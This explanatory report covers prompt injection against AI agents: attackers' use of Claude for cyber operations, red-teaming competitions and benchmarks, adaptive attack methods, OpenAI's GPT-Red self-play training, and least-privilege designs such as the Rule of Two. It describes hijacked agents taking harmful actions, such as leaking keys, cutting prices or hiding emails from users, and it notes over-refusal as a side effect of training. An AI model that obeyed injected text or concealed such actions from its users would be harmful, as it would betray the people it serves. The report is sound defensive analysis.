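GTG-1002 was far from typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in). Most of these attackers wanted help preparing an attack rather than an agent to run it.

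The researchers also scored each account by the attacker's threat profile, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about 30 of the cataloged methods, no more than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its software let Claude link those methods into one operation. A developer that judges each request by its method could easily overlook such a group, which supports OpenAI's decision to assess whole campaigns.

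By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar operations by many kinds of attackers. Russian-speaking spies had agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognized it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and they found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These attackers used Claude to overcome both of the old limits, the shortages of exploits and skilled people.

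Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They are easier to check than the GTG-1002 report because Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of them, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. The cases therefore involve weaker models and are only a partial guide to what attackers would do with one like Astra.

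Several of the attackers also used other people's accounts. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed his requests with the key owners' requests. Another group broke into a company that sells AI services and used the company's keys to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

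## How is a model tested for prompt injection before release?

Unlike an attacker with stolen keys, a stranger who plants instructions in a bug report doesn't need to use anyone's account, because the billing company's own agent opens the report. To test for this, developers give an agent an ordinary task, put hostile instructions in the material it will read, and count how often it follows them. The results depend heavily on the details of the test. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one test, while in another, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time.

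### What a test has to specify

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a bug report could hijack an agent that works on billing code. The tester needs to give the agent a real task, such as finding the fault that charges customers twice, because otherwise a useless agent that ignored every bug report would get a perfect score. The tester also decides which text the attacker controls (perhaps the body of one report, but not the invoice code) and what counts as a successful attack (perhaps the company's access keys reaching an outside address). Finally, the tester sets how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the safeguards around the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming text, are running.

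*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan made these choices for a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The agent used specialized tools for work such as shopping or finance in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario had one gap for the attacker to fill, in a place where an outsider could plausibly write. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

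In most scenarios, an attack had to meet two conditions to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those, so the published attack success rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second condition excluded about three-quarters of the attempts that met the first. A company that wants to know how often its keys would be stolen, whether or not the reply hid the theft, should therefore expect higher rates than the published ones.

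In other ways the test favored the attacker. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while the stranger who files a bug report knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates include every participant's clumsy attempts, and a skilled attacker could succeed more often. The agents also had only one turn to act, so the competition didn't cover attacks that unfold over a night's work.

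### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The test that takes the least effort is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, made this easy for agents. It gives an agent office tasks, such as managing a company's Slack workspace, and plants instructions in the results that the agent's tools return. Researchers can add attacks, but they have often tested new defenses only on the supplied ones. A fixed list shows whether one model does better than another on those attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how a model will handle new attacks, especially if the developer designed the defense with that list in mind.

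In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. To measure how misleading such results can be, the team used adaptive attacks, which it revised in response to each defense.

All their methods used the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model proposed the attacks and learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a genetic algorithm used a language model to mutate the most promising attacks. A third used the target's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help most. The researchers also ran a competition in which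 more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand.

More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defenses. Two of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate against them was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's own attacks, but above 95% for both with the genetic algorithm. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

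Separate classifiers that scan text for injections did little better. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful injections looked like routine company policy, so a classifier could catch them only by also blocking a lot of harmless text.

Another defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. The genetic algorithm got past MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Relying on secrecy is therefore risky for a product that thousands of people can study.

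Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see how suspicious each attempt had looked. A 95% success rate under those conditions does not mean that a stranger with one bug report would succeed as often. But the results show that a score of 1% on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defense will hold against someone trying to beat it.

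Nasr and colleagues also found that automated attackers could miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers may have improved relative to humans since then. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on an internal copy of Gray Swan's arena, compared with 13% for human testers. The models that judge whether an attack succeeded can also be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

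### Public competitions as a source of attacks

Developers get many of their test attacks from competitions, because few can hire hundreds of inventive attackers for every release. Gray Swan and AISI ran one such competition in March and April 2025. According to Towards AI, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and nearly every agent failed within 100 attempts.

The later arena attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan hid the models' names to discourage participants from focusing on a particular developer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. But at least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that Gray Swan included in the results,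 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants had not run out of attacks when it ended. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's capability, measured by its score on hard science questions, and its resistance to injection. They think the developer's training methods matter more.

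After the competition, researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer testing a strong model therefore needs attacks from people who have beaten strong models.

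Gray Swan now builds benchmarks from new competitions. It selects attacks that work on many models and replays them on models that developers are about to release. The benchmark is still a fixed list, with the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified, but the attacks are much harder and Gray Swan keeps adding to them. Anthropic switched to this benchmark after several releases of its models scored close to the maximum on Gray Swan's older one.

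Selecting only strong attacks raises the success rate. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of all attempts in the competition but on 2.5% of the selected attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attackers succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

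### Why Astra scores both 99.79% and 8.5%

In OpenAI's internal test, which uses automated attacks from GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan then tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks' estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

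One reason for the gap is that the two figures count different things. In the internal test, 0.21% of individual attempts succeeded. Gray Swan's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. If there are S scenarios, and p_s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario s, the success rate within k independent attempts is

(1/S) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_s)^k]

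where the sum runs over all the scenarios. If Astra had a 0.21% chance of failing in every scenario, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. An uneven weakness would make the total lower still. The number of attempts therefore explains less than half of the 8.5%, and Gray Swan's attacks must also have been harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's.

That isn't surprising, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on many models. OpenAI's internal test also used the same kind of automated attacker that the company used to train Astra, and a model may do better against the kind of attacker it was trained against than against unfamiliar ones.

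The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the two tests measure somewhat different abilities. OpenAI released the model in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the average attack success rate in OpenAI's test was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On an earlier edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The versions ranked in the opposite order on the two tests, so a score near 100% in a developer's own test is a poor guide to how a model will do against outside attackers.

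The averages also hide uneven weaknesses like Sonnet 5's on *BrowseSafe++*. Suppose two models each fail 5% of single attempts on average. If the first fails equally often in every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 54% of the time. If the second fails half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, that figure is about 10%. On Gray Swan's earlier edition, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If Sol had been equally weak in every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, so Sol's failures were concentrated in some of the scenarios.

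The success rate for a single attempt is more relevant to an attacker who files one bug report, while the rate for 15 attempts is more relevant to one who can keep filing reports until one works. A real company's chance of a breach also depends on how often it is attacked and what its agent has permission to do, so neither rate measures that chance.

### Results for coding, browsers and computer use

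Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on almost the same set of Gray Swan attacks, 1,804 in 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

Only five of Gray Swan's 7,124 attack runs succeeded, so the difference between coding and tool use could easily be chance. Fable 5.1 also did not produce all of the results. When Anthropic's classifiers detect certain cyber or biology content, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about half the coding runs and 23% of all runs. The older model resisted the attacks about equally well, so the switch didn't weaken security. Still, the score describes the product customers use and is a less precise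 measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker developed by Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. The success rates per attempt are almost identical, but a persistent attacker would have succeeded in a much larger share of the coding scenarios.

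Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, which failed on 7.03% of Shade's coding attempts and in 23 scenarios. Anthropic also ran the coding test with its injection probes switched on, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The probes reduced Opus 5's failures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. The attacker had practiced on the test scenarios beforehand, which real attackers usually can't do. However, it practiced against older models, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

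For browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a large improvement on late 2025, when Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone, and in 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. The headline is still too optimistic, because the 129 scenarios are not a random sample of what agents meet on the web, and a new kind of attack may not resemble any of them. Even in a random sample of that size, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios.

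The weakest setting varies between models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, most models were weakest when using specialized tools, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed more often in computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% of the time with specialized tools. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the same weakness in an extreme form. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company deciding whether to let that model operate its billing software by mouse and keyboard could not rely on a single average for all settings.

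### Which results can be compared

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison between developers. The table shows results on the benchmark's 2026 attacks within 15 attempts. The figure for Google's model also comes from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General blocking classifiers on, injection safeguards off |
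| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | General blocking classifiers on, injection safeguards off |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | General blocking classifiers on, injection safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever Google's public service includes |

The two sets differ by only six attacks, which is too few to explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Safeguards don't obviously explain it either, since Anthropic left its injection safeguards off. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably harder to hijack than Astra with this kind of attack. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash is small enough that different safeguards could explain it.

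The comparison may still be unfair because participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic leaves such models out of its results, and in July it warned that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason. The effect could extend to newer models from the same developer, because Dziemian and colleagues found that model families tend to have their own weak points. They also gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, which it could use in training. A low score on later attacks of the same type might then partly reflect training on those attacks.

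Results from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable, even for the same model. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan retested Opus 5 with Anthropic's classifiers switched on. Sol's rate rose from 20.0% to 27.0% between the July edition and the one OpenAI used for Astra. Astra's 8.5% is less than twice Opus 5's September rate, but comparing it with the July rate would make Astra look about four times as easy to hijack.

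Developers' own tests are even harder to compare. OpenAI's 99.79% and Anthropic's results with Shade come from different attackers, scenarios and definitions of success, so readers can't use them to judge which company's model is safer. They are more useful for tracking one developer's progress, if the test stays the same. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, while the later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios in the July results. This is most likely because the attacker improved, not because the model got worse.

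## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Training can make a model much harder to hijack, but no developer has shown that it can make one immune. The basic method is to rank the sources of a model's input and reward the model for following the higher-ranking source when two conflict. OpenAI also trains a second model to attack the first, so the training examples get harder as the model improves. GPT-5.6 resists nearly all the direct injections this attacker writes but still fails on a substantial share of the hardest indirect ones.

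### Ranking text by its source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that prompt injection works because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They proposed ranking the system message first, the user's message second and text returned by tools last. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user. For the billing agent, OpenAI's own rules would now come first, followed by the company's configuration of the agent, the engineer's request and finally the bug reports.

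A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction when it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a chatbot that a company set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but ignore a customer who tells it to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues therefore created two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts with different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

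"The Instruction Hierarchy" simplified the problem by treating every instruction in web pages and tool results as hostile. That works for a chatbot looking up a basketball score, but an agent trained this way might ignore the steps in a legitimate bug report. The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on attack tests by up to 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to provoke such refusals, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

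OpenAI published a successor in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the responses a model may give. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the highest. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one response is in both sets, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise

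The model follows instructions in order of rank, ignoring any that would make it disobey a higher rank. Taken literally, this rule doesn't stop the model from obeying the stranger's injection. An agent can fix the billing fault and also send the company's access keys to an outside address, so the two instructions conflict only if someone of higher rank has forbidden the second. The model still has to infer what the engineer wouldn't want. Wallace and colleagues had covered this case by counting unrelated instructions as conflicting.

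The training tasks in *IH-Challenge* use simple rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model writes, tests and revises a lower-ranking message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. To measure the effect on GPT-5-Mini, the researchers paid 127 people to attack it before and after training. Those who succeeded at each type of task split a bounty, usually $510. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts against the trained version.

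The training also helped the model resist attacks on agents, although the simple rules didn't involve such attacks. The model went from resisting 44% of a fixed internal set of prompt injections to resisting all of them. The gain on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, was much smaller, from 88% to 91%. But when the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

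### Training an attacker and a defender together

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could test and revise drafts in a simulator that ran the agent on the planted text. OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had found only simple failures, such as getting an agent to produce a set phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI's December update to Atlas included a version of the agent trained against this attacker.

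GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the method to many kinds of agents. It also trains the attacker and the models it attacks at the same time, which is called self-play. OpenAI describes each round roughly as follows:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as repairing some code, and a model to act as the defender.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as sending an access key to an outside address.
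3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft. It then submits one final version.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
5. The system puts the final attack into the task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
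7. The system updates both models based on their rewards.

The rules in step 4 come from a threat model that limits what GPT-Red can see and change. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and it gets a limited number of trial runs. Without these limits, GPT-Red could succeed by rewriting parts of the task that no outsider controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that don't happen in practice.

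OpenAI's scheme rewards the defender both for resisting injected instructions and for finishing its task, because resistance alone is too easy. A billing agent could resist by ignoring every bug report, but it would then lose the reward for finishing its task.

The attacks have to keep changing because a model trained on a limited set can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others. In self-play, GPT-Red stops earning rewards from an attack once the defenders resist it, so it has to find another. In a smaller OpenAI experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender adapted, then recovered. With only one defender, though, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker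 had learned to look for each model's weak points.

For the full run, OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its released models. It then had GPT-Red write injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, which keeps a capable attack tool away from outsiders.

### What GPT-Red can break

GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84% to 13% in OpenAI's copy of Gray Swan's arena. It had not trained on the arena's scenarios, so its skill carried over to new ones. However, the target was GPT-5.1, an older model from before OpenAI started training its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors.

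GPT-Red's lead came partly from being able to try its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it lacked this access and much better when it had it. OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider.

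The vending-machine test was more realistic. Andon Labs had built an agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but it covers only one agent, and few outsiders would have such a close copy of their target.

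OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack Codex, its coding agent, in ten data-theft scenarios kept out of training. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. For comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the same tools, and each attacker had three runs. The two did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The self-play training therefore seems to have taught GPT-Red something that a strong general model lacks, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

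OpenAI's newer models resist GPT-Red much better. When the company reran the arena exercise on its models from GPT-5.3 onward, the attacks' average success rate fell with each model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. The arena exercise left out the safeguards that surround a model in a product, so real attackers would face more obstacles.

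These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because successive models differ in many other ways. Better evidence for self-play comes from another of OpenAI's smaller experiments, in which it trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

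### Does the resistance carry over to other attacks?

A model could score well against GPT-Red just by learning to recognize its style. To check for this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some sets of tasks out of the training, including all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests during training and ended up resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. The improvement on coding is some evidence against Ye and colleagues' view that defenses mostly memorize known attacks. But even in its best result, the model failed on more than a tenth of the attacks, so it is far from secure. Grading errors probably account for some of the failures.

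GPT-Red wrote all of those attacks, so they provide little evidence about other attackers. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 arena. After a person corrected a grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every one. This is limited evidence of robustness, because people had written the attacks to beat older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

Gray Swan's benchmark of selected human attacks is a harder test. In July, single attempts on it succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to GPT-Red's success rate in the arena exercise. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it suggests that the resistance Sol learned from GPT-Red's attacks also helps against human attackers, though much less against those who can try repeatedly.

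None of these tests used an attacker trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could try its attacks on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's paper reports no further training against that model. In *IH-Challenge*, an attacker kept improving against a frozen model, which suggests that an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would find more weaknesses.

The training also covers some kinds of attack better than others. GPT-Red puts each injection into one tool result or one set of files, so it doesn't practice spreading an attack over several sources. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, attacks spread this way worked much better against GPT-5.1 than a single injection did. GPT-Red did practice some attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and some that hide instructions in images. It made these images with an image generator, and they included an altered receipt and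 an advertisement in a screenshot of a web page. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on both kinds of attack. This gap could matter for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, where several other developers' models have been weakest.

### Did the models stay useful?

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for improper refusals. The claim about capabilities is plausible because the defenders in self-play lose reward if they don't finish their tasks. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and gives no figures in its announcement or paper, so outsiders can't check the claim from what it has published.

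In the earlier experiment, GPT-5-Mini became slightly worse on some measures after training. It did as well as before on hard science questions and slightly better in mathematics. But when graders compared its answers with those of o1, an older OpenAI model, the share it won fell from 71% to 66%. Its score on a measure of users' preferences also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

The model would have lost much more helpfulness without a group of training tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and the model loses reward for refusing. In one task, the instructions give a password and state that it isn't confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%, while its safety score rose only from 96% to 97%. A developer that measured only resistance would have picked the model trained without these tasks, which was worse overall.

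The mistake that matters most to the billing company is an agent ignoring the legitimate steps in a customer's bug report. General science and mathematics tests wouldn't detect this. Detecting it would require tasks in which the agent has to act on some of what strangers write.

### Can training ever be enough?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks a model probably can't be trained to ignore injected instructions, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and training only adds one on top. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

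Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would depend on its harness to label each piece of text with the right source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust privileged text makes a wrong label more dangerous, because the model will give untrusted text more influence if it is labeled as privileged. One attack of this kind came to light in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a model's hidden reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, so that the software can send it back later. Researchers got a model to include harmful instructions in its reasoning, then passed that reasoning to another model, which was much more likely to follow instructions from this source. After the researchers reported the problem, their attacks stopped working.

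Willison (2026) accepts that developers' training has made injection much harder. He was commenting on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. He still wouldn't use such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed. His caution is reasonable, because even if the emails were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes in 6,000 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

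Anthropic reported a stronger result from a test it commissioned of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. Because auto mode was on, the result doesn't show how much the models' own training contributed. In posts collected as *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), Willison was cautious about this claim too and asked for more independent confirmation.

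Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time. Willison first presented it as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the agent had never obeyed a hostile instruction. The attacker had set up the agent's environment so that an ordinary-looking step ran harmful code. The attack shows that an outsider can hijack an agent without giving it any instructions to ignore, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result on injections.

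Developers don't claim that training will solve the problem completely. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams that target people, and called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company argues that it can keep making attacks more difficult and expensive. It can see its models' internals and reasoning, it knows its own defenses, and it has more computing power than most attackers, so it hopes to find new attacks before they do. It also expects that practicing against more resistant models will improve each new version of GPT-Red, which would then help train still more resistant models. The falling failure rates fit this prediction so far, but attackers will also have stronger models.

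Both sides therefore expect some injections to succeed, but they disagree in practice about how much to entrust to a model that rarely fails. An occasional failure may be acceptable if the billing agent can only draft changes for an engineer to review, but is much harder to accept if the agent can send out access keys or alter the live payment database. In that case, one successful injection among thousands of bug reports would cause serious harm.

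## Can the system around the model limit what an injection does?

The billing agent can't send out access keys it can't read, even if a bug report contains instructions to do so. Security engineers give a program only the access its task requires, an approach they call least privilege. This limits what the agent can reach when an injection gets past the model's training. Stricter designs also keep strangers' text from influencing which actions the agent takes. These designs have stopped nearly all the injections researchers have tried on them, but they leave more tasks unfinished and are poorly suited to open-ended overnight work.

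### Designing for the injection that works

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The clerk's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds regardless of what the clerk believes. An agent that reads strangers' messages needs similar limits, because the most effective injections now resemble the lies people tell clerks. In 2025, outside researchers reported an injection that looked like a colleague's email about a restructuring. It asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance" system, and it worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks, because catching them means spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

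OpenAI looks for paths between sources and sinks. A source is anything through which an attacker can influence the agent, such as a bug report. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending email. The attacker needs both, so a developer can stop the attack by blocking the path between them, even if the report misleads the model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

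*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, met all three by itself. It let an agent read issues that anyone can file on a public project, open the user's private code, and publish a change that exposed that code. Companies have usually fixed such holes by blocking the route for sending data out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers, because the hole may exist only in the combination.

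The billing agent also meets all three conditions. It can read access keys and customer records, it opens bug reports from strangers, and it has email and a web browser. Removing the email tool would not be enough, because the agent can also send data out by loading a web page whose address contains the stolen text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

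- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that involves sending nothing to anyone, such as a deceived agent wiping the payment database. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check on them. The billing company could follow the rule in three ways.

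| What the agent gives up | How it works overnight | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only code and reports written by staff | Customers' own descriptions of the fault |
| Sensitive systems and private data | It works on a copy of the code, with invented payments and no real keys | Faults that appear only with real records |
| Changes and communication | It reads everything but has no outside connection, and leaves a draft fix | Any repair before the engineer arrives |

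In Meta's example, an internal coding agent takes the first approach, filtering its data by who wrote it. The other two approaches suit the billing agent better because its job is to act on customers' reports.

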